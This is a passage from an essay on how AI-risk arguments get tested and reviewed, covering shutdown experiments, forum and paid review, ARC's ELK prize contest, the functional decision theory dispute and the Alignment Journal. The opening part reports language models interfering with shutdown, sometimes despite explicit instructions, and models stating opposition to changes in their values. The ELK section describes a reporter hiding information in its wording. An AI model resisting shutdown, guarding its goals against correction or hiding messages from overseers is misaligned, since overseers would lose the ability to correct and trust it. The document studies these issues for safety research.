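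The two studies use "coherent" in different senses, so their results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues call a model coherent if its stated choices fit a single ranking, whereas Hägele and colleagues call it coherent if its repeated attempts at a task go wrong in the same way. A model could rank all 500 outcomes without any circular preferences and still make a different programming mistake on each attempt. A model with circular preferences could also give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a particular science question. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms define a third sense of coherence, which neither study tests in full.

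### Interference with shutdown

The prediction that AI systems will protect themselves seemed to come true in 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple problems to solve and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. A few did so even after being told to allow the shutdown.

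In July of that year, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked into the cause. They found that the models' written reasoning was mostly about finishing the problems. The instructions were also unclear, because the models were told to solve every problem but not whether that mattered more than allowing the shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering.

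This was a good test because the two explanations predict different results. A system with a general drive to survive would have a reason to resist however clear the instructions were, so continued interference would have counted against the explanation based on unclear instructions. The interference stopped, which counts against such a drive, at least in those models.

Palisade Research then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. How often the models interfered with shutdown depended on how clearly and firmly the instruction to allow it was worded. But some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Models were also more likely to disobey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions that usually take precedence. Neither ambiguity nor a drive to survive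 easily explains this, because an instruction in the system prompt should be harder to misread as optional, and a system trying to survive has no obvious reason to behave differently depending on where the instruction appears.

A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its problems fits the theory of instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a survival instinct. The model has the same kind of reason to resist as Omohundro's chess machine. The DeepMind result shows that a clear instruction can remove that reason, because the model's goal is then to solve problems only until someone stops it.

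A stricter test would keep the instructions clear and vary whether a shutdown leaves the task unfinished. In some runs, researchers could tell the model that another system will finish the problems if the model is switched off. If the model interfered only when the work would otherwise go unfinished, it would be protecting the task. If it interfered either way, that would be better evidence that it was protecting itself. If models strongly committed to a long task never interfered, even when they could and nobody had told them not to, that would count against the prediction that they resist shutdown for instrumental reasons.

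Current models are also an imperfect test of a prediction about more capable systems with long-term goals. A model solving a few simple problems gains very little by avoiding shutdown, so complying with a shutdown doesn't show what it would do if it had much more to lose. It may also recognize the scenario as a test, as GPT-5.5 did when researchers told it what its grader preferred.

*Utility Engineering* has evidence on two predictions, that AI systems will protect their goals and that they will seek power. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare possible futures, including some in which the model's preference between two outcomes would be reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences, which fits Omohundro's claim that systems will guard their goals against change. But larger models were also more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI power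 through physical force, and models' moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't change with size.

Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences, and they say their results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. Researchers could test whether these preferences predict behaviour by giving the same models a chance to interfere with their own retraining. If the models that said they most disliked having their values changed interfered no more often than the rest, their answers would be poor evidence that AI systems will guard their goals.

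## Review on forums, by paid reviewers and through prizes

Experiments can test a prediction, but somebody still has to notice when an argument doesn't support its conclusion. In AI safety, commenters on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have often done this. The team behind LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018, after a trial that began in July, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism.

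When the forum launched, its founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference. They chose a forum because they expected it to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review, which would help a young field develop good standards.

### Who can post, and what votes show

Anyone with an account can write on LessWrong, but the Alignment Forum is selective. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, a guide from 2021, the forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post directly and promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify for membership. Non-members could submit a post, which appeared on LessWrong immediately. Moderators then took up to three days to decide whether to publish it on the Alignment Forum too, and if they declined, they had to give the writer at least one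 sentence of explanation.

This selection can shut out competent critics. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher who had helped write 70 summaries of recent papers on interpreting machine-learning models complained that moderators had refused them membership after a long and opaque process.

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, which gives each a score called karma. The Alignment Forum shows only the karma from its own members, so that scores reflect the opinions of technical researchers. *Welcome & FAQ!* describes this rating as a kind of peer review, but votes don't include reasons, so readers can't tell whether someone who voted for a proof checked every line or just liked the conclusion.

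LessWrong also holds an annual review of older posts. Users nominate posts, vote on which ones deserve attention, write public reviews, and vote again. Turner rewrote his post on power-seeking for one of these reviews.

### Fast but uneven

Turner published his first correction in the same month as the post, faster than most journals could have. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* mostly criticizes the field's habits, but it credits both forums with detailed, good-faith discussions at a speed that traditional venues rarely manage. Forum critics also choose what they criticize, so they may care enough to be very thorough, as Ofer was when he spent longer on Turner's paper than any editor would have asked him to.

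Criticism on forums is voluntary, though. By 2021 the Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or 4.5 comments per post. That average includes questions, thanks and authors' replies, so there must be fewer serious criticisms per post, and many posts may have had none. What gets criticized also depends on what interests readers. In a survey of 34 early users, new theoretical research scored 4.4 out of 5 for interest, while informal discussion of core background questions about advanced AI scored 3.3. Many of the faulty steps in arguments about AI risk are assumptions about those background questions.

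Even a famous forum post can go without anyone checking its calculations. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, who had co-written the paper on flaws in risk estimates, argued on the EA Forum that a popular way of improving language models with reinforcement learning might be near its limit. He got his figures by comparing slopes on charts that had no numbers on an axis. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) reports that six months later, after a series of forum discussions, nobody had independently reconstructed the calculation. One critic had disputed the argument on mathematical grounds, and newer experiments had changed the evidence. The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, hadn't audited the figures either, and was asking whether it was too late for an audit to be useful.

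Deference to prominent authors is harder to measure. Some of the field's best-known writers repeated the mistaken claim about coherence theorems. Readers may have trusted those writers, or found the claim so plausible that they never looked up the theorems.

When someone finds a fault in an argument, readers of the original may never hear about it, partly because of how LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share comments. Comments by Alignment Forum members appear on both sites, but a non-member's comment on LessWrong usually stays there unless someone promotes it. A researcher who reads only the Alignment Forum can therefore miss the best rebuttal to an argument. Authors can correct the post, as Turner did, but the correction doesn't reach people who have already read the post or who know it only from citations.

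### Attempts at deeper review

In 2021 Shimi, Collman and Perret began writing long reviews of forum posts. They said in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* that they wanted to find out what peer review for alignment would look like. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* argued that work published only on the forum or as a preprint rarely gets deep feedback.

One reader asked whether the reviewers had the authors' permission, since a public review might be unpleasant enough to discourage people from writing. One of the three reviewers answered that anyone who publishes research on an open forum should value a thoughtful review, but agreed that notifying authors first was good policy.

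The reviews did not become a lasting institution. When LessWrong's annual review reached posts from 2021, its organizers were still hearing that the field needed more review. They invited alignment researchers to use the annual review as a trial, and users nominated 88 alignment posts. The organizers hesitated to set up anything more official, partly because of the field's lack of shared quality standards and partly because of their own lack of time to maintain it.

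The discussion that followed suggests that such efforts lapse because reviews take a lot of work. One person who reviewed a forum post about how language models work internally recorded spending about eight hours on it, half of that rereading the paper and earlier research. At that rate, reviewing each of the 88 posts once would take about 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. Shah already sent private comments to authors, and estimated that making them public would take perhaps ten times as much effort, because strangers with very different backgrounds would have to understand them.

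There was also little demand for criticism. Farquhar, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and hard to use, so authors will ask for less of it than they need. He suggested paying for careful reviews.

Shah doubted forum reviews would be any good. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing and to neglect its details. He also thought reviewers would need better judgement than the authors. Another commenter objected that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah agreed, but still didn't expect them to catch much, because few commenters knew enough machine learning. His own correction of Turner shows that a detailed review can work when the reviewer has the right expertise, but people with that expertise are scarce and usually busy with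 their own research.

### Criticism from outside

Ahmed and co-authors (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine its online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read an argument on a forum, get a job through people who accept it, and then write papers that the forum discusses.

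When arguments spread this way, agreement is weaker evidence for them. Ten people accepting an argument after each checking it separately is good evidence for it, but agreement among ten people who all learned it from the same post adds much less. The arguments may still be right, because a sound argument can spread in the same way.

When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, it drew three comments, none of which discussed whether its claims were true. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't identify the main point, the person who had shared the paper replied that they hadn't written it, and the third comment was about how to format long abstracts.

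An article in Transformer similarly argues that much of the field lives and works in a few places, often with the same funders and friends, so groupthink can be mistaken for truth. It also acknowledges that close networks make research faster, and that academics have cliques too. Transformer has the same main funder as much of the field, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

In a preliminary study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that nine had a substantive discussion of their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Navaie also did all the coding alone, and a fuller study is under way. The sample covered experimental and applied topics such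 as interpretability, so it isn't direct evidence about theoretical arguments. A paper could also have been checked thoroughly in forum comments without citing them. The result still suggests that researchers find it easier to admit limitations than to get someone else to test their claims.

### Paying academics to read MIRI's papers

A funder that pays for reviews can choose what gets reviewed and who reviews it, so a paper doesn't have to attract volunteers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was considering a grant to MIRI and found its research unusually hard to judge. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, most of them about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that are impractical to prove or disprove.

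Open Philanthropy had two of its four technical advisers read each of the four written papers, and it commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, on a method called logical induction, had no outside review because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential. One Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. Open Philanthropy then published the reviews of three papers without the reviewers' names.

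Reviewers generally found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy's summary compared the combined output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI through deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

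Before the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, the verdict was weak evidence about MIRI's progress. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed by 90% of poor research programmes and 80% of good ones, a bad review should lower a funder's confidence that a programme is good only from 50% to about 47%.

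But anyone can use a prediction like this to excuse any bad review, and one result counts against it. The reviewer of a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, about a proof assistant that reasons about its own proofs, called it impressive work that few computer scientists could have done. That paper had appeared at a specialist conference, and its field had clear standards for judging it, which the reviewers lacked for most of the other papers.

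In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable but thought some disagreements would need a longer conversation. It suggested that its explanations might have been weak, or that the importance of the results was hard to see from the papers alone. A year later Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. Both grants reflected more than Open Philanthropy's assessment of the research. In 2016 it also wanted to support a variety of approaches, reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early, and compensate MIRI's staff for the time spent on the review.

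The exercise mainly assessed whether the research was important and how fast it was progressing, so its reviews are not a reliable guide to whether a paper's results are correct.

### Twelve reviewers and one report

Open Philanthropy also asked for reviews of Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which Carlsmith had written as its employee. The report splits the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

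- *Timelines*: people can build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks, and can afford to.
- *Incentives*: there are strong incentives to build them.
- *Alignment difficulty*: it is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
- *High-impact failures*: some of these systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage.
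- *Disempowerment*: this leads to nearly all of humanity permanently losing power.
- *Catastrophe*: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their comments and estimates. Later, with money from Open Philanthropy, the company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with the superforecasters' medians and with the estimates of two reviewers who disagreed sharply with each other, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

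| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The twelve overall estimates ranged from about one in five million (Thorstad) to above 77% (Soares). Half the reviewers gave 2% or less and half gave 3.5% or more, so the median was close to Carlsmith's own figure. That median depends heavily on who is asked. Soares, Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland all gave 30% or more, while four academic philosophers (Thorstad, Tarsney, David Wallace and Ben Levinstein) all gave 12% or less.

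Splitting the argument into premises shows where people disagree. Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave almost the same probabilities for timelines and for the last premise. Nearly all of the difference between them came from alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo's probability was 750 times Thorstad's, and disempowerment, where it was 190 times as high. The written comments explain some of the low numbers. Thorstad wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. Ben Garfinkel also doubted instrumental convergence as Carlsmith had stated it, and thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't seek power.

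Some reviewers objected to the multiplication itself because they worried about the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone who commits it splits a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a small total because they overlook that the steps support one another or that other routes lead to the same result. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low". He thought the steps should be the things that must go right for people to survive. Multiplying those steps can give a high risk even when each is likely to go well. If survival required four successes, each with a probability of 80% given the ones before, the chance of catastrophe would be 59%.

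The reviews didn't bring people much closer to agreement. Carlsmith, who had by then raised his own estimate to more than 10%, wrote that the superforecasters' arguments had not moved him much, and that he didn't know how far to defer to their numbers on such long-term questions. Their answers were also hard to reconcile with one another. They gave an 80% chance that the systems in the first premise would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by that date. The two definitions differ, but it is hard to tell whether that explains the gap.

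### A prize for surviving counterexamples

Prizes can attract people no editor or funder would have thought to ask. MIRI told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that, with enough money, it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions. Kosoy, who won an earlier alignment prize for an essay on her research plans, said she probably wouldn't have written it without the prize, because she is usually reluctant to publish anything that lacks a substantial theorem.

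In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the best-documented contest. ARC is a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had advised on MIRI's papers. The contest concerned an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks normal, but the predictor may still represent the fact that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a way to train another part, the *reporter*, to answer truthfully when someone asks whether the diamond is still there. It called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

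People can grade the reporter's answers only when they know the truth. In those cases, a reporter that describes what happened gets full marks, but so does one that says whatever a person watching the video would believe. ARC called the first a *direct translator* and the second a *human simulator*. A successful training method has to produce a direct translator.

ARC treated the search as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples ARC already had. A proposal qualified for at least $5,000, even if it didn't solve the problem, if it survived all of them, so that the breaker would have to assume something new to defeat it. Once ARC posted a new counterexample, later entries had to survive it too.

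Several entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI system with some task, since true information should be useful. ARC countered that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, just as two card players might agree that "fine" means a good hand and "OK" a bad one. Entrants responded by standardizing the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then imagined a reporter that hides its message in details people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC thought a reporter could nearly always hide information in its wording, so proposals that failed in that way received only honourable mentions. Proposals that forced ARC to use the second counterexample won prizes, because that counterexample needed a substantial new assumption.

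Another proposal was to penalize a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief raises the screen a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. What happens to the diamond is almost the same each time, so a direct translator's answers barely change. A human simulator reports each theft until the one a viewer can't see, then suddenly says the diamond is safe. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but can greatly change the world it describes, so a direct translator would be penalized too.

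The first round had 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in prizes, the largest of them $20,000. ARC would also have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, who had helped decide MIRI's grant in 2016, if he had not been on its board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, which ARC had reserved for an idea that was new to it and either looked very promising or could be refuted only with another new idea.

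ARC was pleased with the quality of the almost 200 entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals were more similar than it had expected, so they amounted to far fewer than 200 independent attempts at the problem.

The rule has an advantage over votes and probability estimates, because a proposal fails for a stated reason that anyone can examine. Entrants could then repair their proposal or argue that ARC's case was impossible. The judging was less exact than the rule. ARC admitted that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no time to correct its mistakes.

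The rule is also very demanding, since one conceivable failure is enough to break a proposal. ARC acknowledged that the situations it imagined might never arise. One critic thought it more natural to rank proposals by how likely they were to work. The breaker's counterexample may also be faulty. Some entrants proposed compressing the predictor's knowledge so that the reporter couldn't tell what a person would believe. ARC's counterexample to this, in its simplest form, required listing every possible state of the world, and ARC wasn't sure any computer could run a practical version.

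## Peer review and the new alignment journal

Forum readers and prize entrants choose which arguments to examine, but in academic peer review an editor asks a few specialists, called referees or reviewers, to read a paper and advise on whether to publish it. So even a difficult paper by an unknown author gets a careful reader, if the editor can find a suitable one.

### What referees look for

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. A referee doesn't have to agree with the conclusion, and Schwarz is rarely convinced by the published papers he reads. Even so, leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

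Machine-learning conferences review papers in large batches, assigning all the reviewers at once and announcing all the decisions together. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which used this system until October, says it matched papers with whoever was available, not necessarily with experts. The fixed decision date also meant some papers got less attention than they deserved, for example when a reviewer didn't submit a review.

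Neither journals nor conferences suit theoretical work on alignment well. The editors of the new Alignment Journal say that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the problems that motivate the research, while conferences favour short-term gains in capability over long-term understanding. A theorem about shutdown doesn't improve a benchmark score, and few people know both the relevant mathematics and the arguments about AI risk. Prejudice between academics and alignment researchers makes the problem worse. The organizers of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* report that some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and reinvent existing ideas, and that some alignment researchers think academics are slow and avoid the hard problems. The organizers see substantial truth in many of these complaints.

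More refereeing may not help. When *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* proposed a journal, a commenter with a few publications in physics replied that the only useful comment they had ever received from a referee pointed out a typo in an equation. The record in AI safety is mixed. One NeurIPS reviewer found real shortcomings in Turner's power-seeking paper, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper on containment under a title that claims more than its theorem shows.

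### The functional decision theory dispute

Referees' reports are normally confidential, so outsiders rarely see what a referee objected to. Schwarz made an exception for *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, two well-known figures from outside academia. The paper proposed an alternative to the two accounts of rational choice that philosophers mainly discuss. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent picks the action with the best effects. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), it picks the action that would be the best news. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), as MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarizes it, the agent picks the output of its decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm.

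Suppose the police arrest a woman and her clone, who think alike, and question them separately. If both confess, each gets five years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. If the woman follows causal decision theory, she confesses, because confessing shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does. If she follows functional decision theory, she reasons that she and her clone are running the same algorithm and so will make the same choice. She stays silent and serves one year instead of five.

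Schwarz agrees that such cases raise an important issue but thinks FDT gives the wrong answer. His main example is blackmail. Someone has a secret that would ruin them, and a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people's reactions demands $1 to keep it quiet. Schwarz says the victim should of course pay. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that the victim is already being blackmailed, so it is too late to avoid that. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, and says this disagreement was not why he withheld his approval.

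His report concentrated on faults that an author could fix:

- *An unclear definition.* In some passages, the paper evaluates an action by asking what would happen if the agent took it. In others, it asks what would happen if FDT recommended it. These questions can have different answers. If FDT recommended refusing, there would probably be no blackmail, and so nothing to refuse.
- *An impossible supposition.* An algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if FDT gave a different output is like asking what would happen if a correct sum were false. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement of this kind, including that the victim ends up rich and that the victim ends up ruined. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no account of such suppositions and called this an open problem.
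- *A theorem that doesn't carry over.* Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could easily adapt a representation theorem for CDT by the philosopher James Joyce. Schwarz pointed out that the theorem requires an agent's probabilities to stay consistent when the agent supposes that it takes an action, and an impossible supposition probably makes them inconsistent.
- *A vague claim of success.* The paper says repeatedly that FDT agents "outperform" others. A person who already faces the blackmailer does better by paying, while a person with a reputation for refusing may face fewer blackmailers over a lifetime. Which of them does better depends on what one measures.
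- *Missing literature.* The paper didn't mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.

The claim that FDT is more successful comes close to being true only by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares limit it to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. Schwarz replied that supporters of each theory can interpret "depends" to suit their theory, and that the definition seems made for FDT under the only interpretation on which FDT does better.

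Schwarz recommended that the journal invite the authors to resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had been through one round of review. He thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds. He blamed the rejection mainly on the paper's lack of clarity and accuracy, not on its authors being outsiders.

### The argument continues in public

Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to have answered Schwarz directly, but readers defended FDT in the comments on his post for years. In 2022 a commenter called James objected that FDT doesn't always refuse to pay a blackmailer, since the answer depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose paying costs $1, exposure costs $100,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay. If he also mistakenly approaches one in 1,000 of those who would refuse, refusers lose $100 on average,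 so an FDT agent pays. If he mistakenly approaches only one in a million, refusers lose 10 cents on average, so an FDT agent refuses. Schwarz replied that he needed only the second kind of case. Both were right about the theory, but they disagreed about whether a refuser who is approached by mistake, and loses $100,000 to save $1, has chosen rationally.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a choice between two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 to take, and the left-hand one is free but contains a bomb. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the person choosing and put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that the person would take the right-hand one. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, an agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left-hand box even though it can see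 the bomb and knows it will burn to death.

Abram Demski, a researcher who had commented on a draft, replied that MacAskill was judging the choice from the wrong moment. Demski preferred a related and more precise theory, *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw anything. A policy of always taking the left-hand box saves $100 nearly every time and kills the agent once in 10²⁴ cases, so it looks good in advance unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Another commenter noticed that MacAskill hadn't specified what the simulated person sees. If the simulation sees an empty box, someone who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and even a UDT agent will pay the $100. MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the simulation sees a bomb too.

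MacAskill's most useful point is that the two sides are answering different questions. CDT and EDT are accounts of which action is right in a given situation. Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to ask which decision procedure an agent would do best to have, as when they argue that it would be good news to learn that one's daughter follows FDT. A person can consistently think that it is best to be someone who never pays blackmailers and that paying would be the right act. Anyone designing an AI system has good reason to care about the procedure, but the best one depends on the environment the system will operate in, and may not look like FDT, CDT or EDT. The dispute was still going in June 2026, when the LessWrong post *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* argued that decision theories are about rationality and not about how to program an AI. Someone replied that this was an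 attempt to win the argument by definition.

A different paper defending FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), did get into a leading philosophy journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*. Ben Levinstein is an academic decision theorist who later reviewed Carlsmith's report. MIRI had announced the paper in March 2017 (*New paper*, 2017), more than three years before it appeared. The 2017 abstract referred to "fatal counterexamples" to CDT and EDT, and the published version is slightly more cautious, with "fatal" removed. Schwarz had made a similar complaint about the other paper, which he said treated both theories as clearly faulty when many philosophers accept one or the other.

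The paper's publication supports Schwarz's claim that academic philosophy isn't closed to the idea. It doesn't show that referees came to accept FDT, since by his account they can recommend papers they disagree with. His report was unusually valuable because he published it. Readers couldn't have learned from the editors' decision alone which parts of the paper needed repair.

### Nine papers in eight months

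The *Proceedings of ILIAD* was an attempt to combine a journal's careful review with a forum's speed. It grew out of a conference of about 120 people in Berkeley in August and September 2024. The organizers went ahead despite being warned that proceedings were an enormous amount of work.

The organizers published nine papers more than eight months after the conference, a delay they called "silly". They said two months should be the maximum. They randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper two others to review, so people often had to judge work outside their expertise. Keeping a consistent standard was harder than they expected. But they received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and were satisfied with the quality.

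For the next conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organizers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, and a public summary added $100, so the total cost was about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. It's hard to know how much the money helped, because everyone also had a conference deadline to meet.

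The summary, called a *reviewer abstract*, appears next to the authors' abstract. One reviewer writes it, drawing on the whole discussion, to help readers decide whether to read the paper. The instructions are to name specific deficiencies instead of giving a verdict such as "weak". There were very few quarrels with authors over the wording, though the organizers had feared them.

One of these abstracts is for *Communication & Trust*, in which Demski takes up Schwarz and MacAskill's question about "fair" problems and tries to define them. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explains that a problem is unfair if it penalizes a decision procedure for anything other than its pattern of decisions. Demski makes this precise by dividing the world into an agent's interior, boundary and environment. Demski then proves that, in certain fair problems, a UDT agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice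 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, and gives conditions under which that trust is justified.

Herrmann thinks an agreed definition of fairness could help the whole field, but has several reservations. The theorems need strong assumptions, and readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". The framework assumes that different instances of an agent can recognize one another and coordinate. Its treatment of separate observations also favors UDT and FDT over their rivals, so it is of limited use for choosing among these theories. Herrmann's three paragraphs are enough to show a reader that Demski's paper does not settle the argument with Schwarz.

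Another ODYSSEY paper models how general abilities might appear as AI systems grow. Its reviewer, Rif Saurous, warns that nothing in the model learns, and that it remains unclear which parameter values are reasonable or how far to believe the model. Readers will see this warning about an unrealistic formalization before they reach the mathematics.

### How the Alignment Journal works

The experience with ILIAD and ODYSSEY led to a permanent journal, which its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced in March 2026. They proposed paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, and double that for an excellent review. The reviewer would also earn $100 for each week the review came in before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review submitted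 a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one submitted two weeks early with the abstract would earn $1,500.

The editors think an average of about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They warn that money might crowd out the wish to help and that editors might favour their friends. Some government employees and foreign students may not be allowed to accept payment, so the journal would let them direct it to charity. Paying for quality is also difficult because an editor can see whether a review is thorough, but not whether the reviewer has missed an error that nobody else has noticed.

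Review would be *semi-confidential*. Reviewers know who wrote the paper, but authors don't know who is reviewing it, and the discussion stays private so that people can speak frankly. If the journal accepts the paper, it normally publishes the reviewers' names. If it rejects the paper, the authors may make the discussion public, and reviewers may post their own comments, as Schwarz did as an exception.

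The editors also borrow from forums by listing papers under review publicly and letting anyone volunteer to review one, which should attract people who care about the subject. In return, authors can withdraw a paper if they can't accept the wording of the reviewer abstract. If a reviewer has found a serious flaw, withdrawal could remove both the paper and the criticism from the journal, although the authors might still circulate the paper as a preprint.

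The journal has three main criteria for acceptance, set out in the Alignment Journal's statement of its scope:

- *Correctness.* Proofs must be valid and arguments sound. Authors must also state caveats as prominently as their seriousness requires, in the abstract if necessary.
- *Insight.* The paper must improve our understanding of intelligent systems in a principled way. A better benchmark score isn't enough.
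- *Value.* For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing to read now.

The rule about caveats addresses interpretation, where many of the best-known arguments about AI risk go wrong. If the containment paper had gone to this journal, a reviewer could have insisted that its abstract explain the unusual meaning of "contain".

A paper's main claim must also remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The claim can be a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors say they would like more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published work, and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. Much of this material is currently in forum comments. The counterexample to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would qualify, and so might Turner's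 withdrawn attempts to extend his own theorems, if he could say exactly why they failed. Publishing such work in a journal would create a permanent record that people can cite and give researchers a better reason to write it up. The editors said in March that they had no plans yet to publish replications of experiments, even though replications can also show that a published result is wrong.

### Open for submissions

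The editors opened the journal to everyone in October 2026, as planned. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was accepting submissions. They now call the reviewer abstract a "review summary". On the day of the announcement, the journal's homepage showed four papers under review and none published, so there was no evidence yet about how well the system works. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

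Three of the four papers present mathematical results. One is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another system's actions, given that any of the reviewers might be misaligned. Another models how optimizing an imperfect substitute for human values could lead to catastrophe. The third is Cifuentes's extension of Google DeepMind's theorem that general agents contain world models. This paper should be a good test of the review summaries, because readers can easily take "contain" in its title to mean more than the theorem shows. The fourth paper surveys the weaknesses of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

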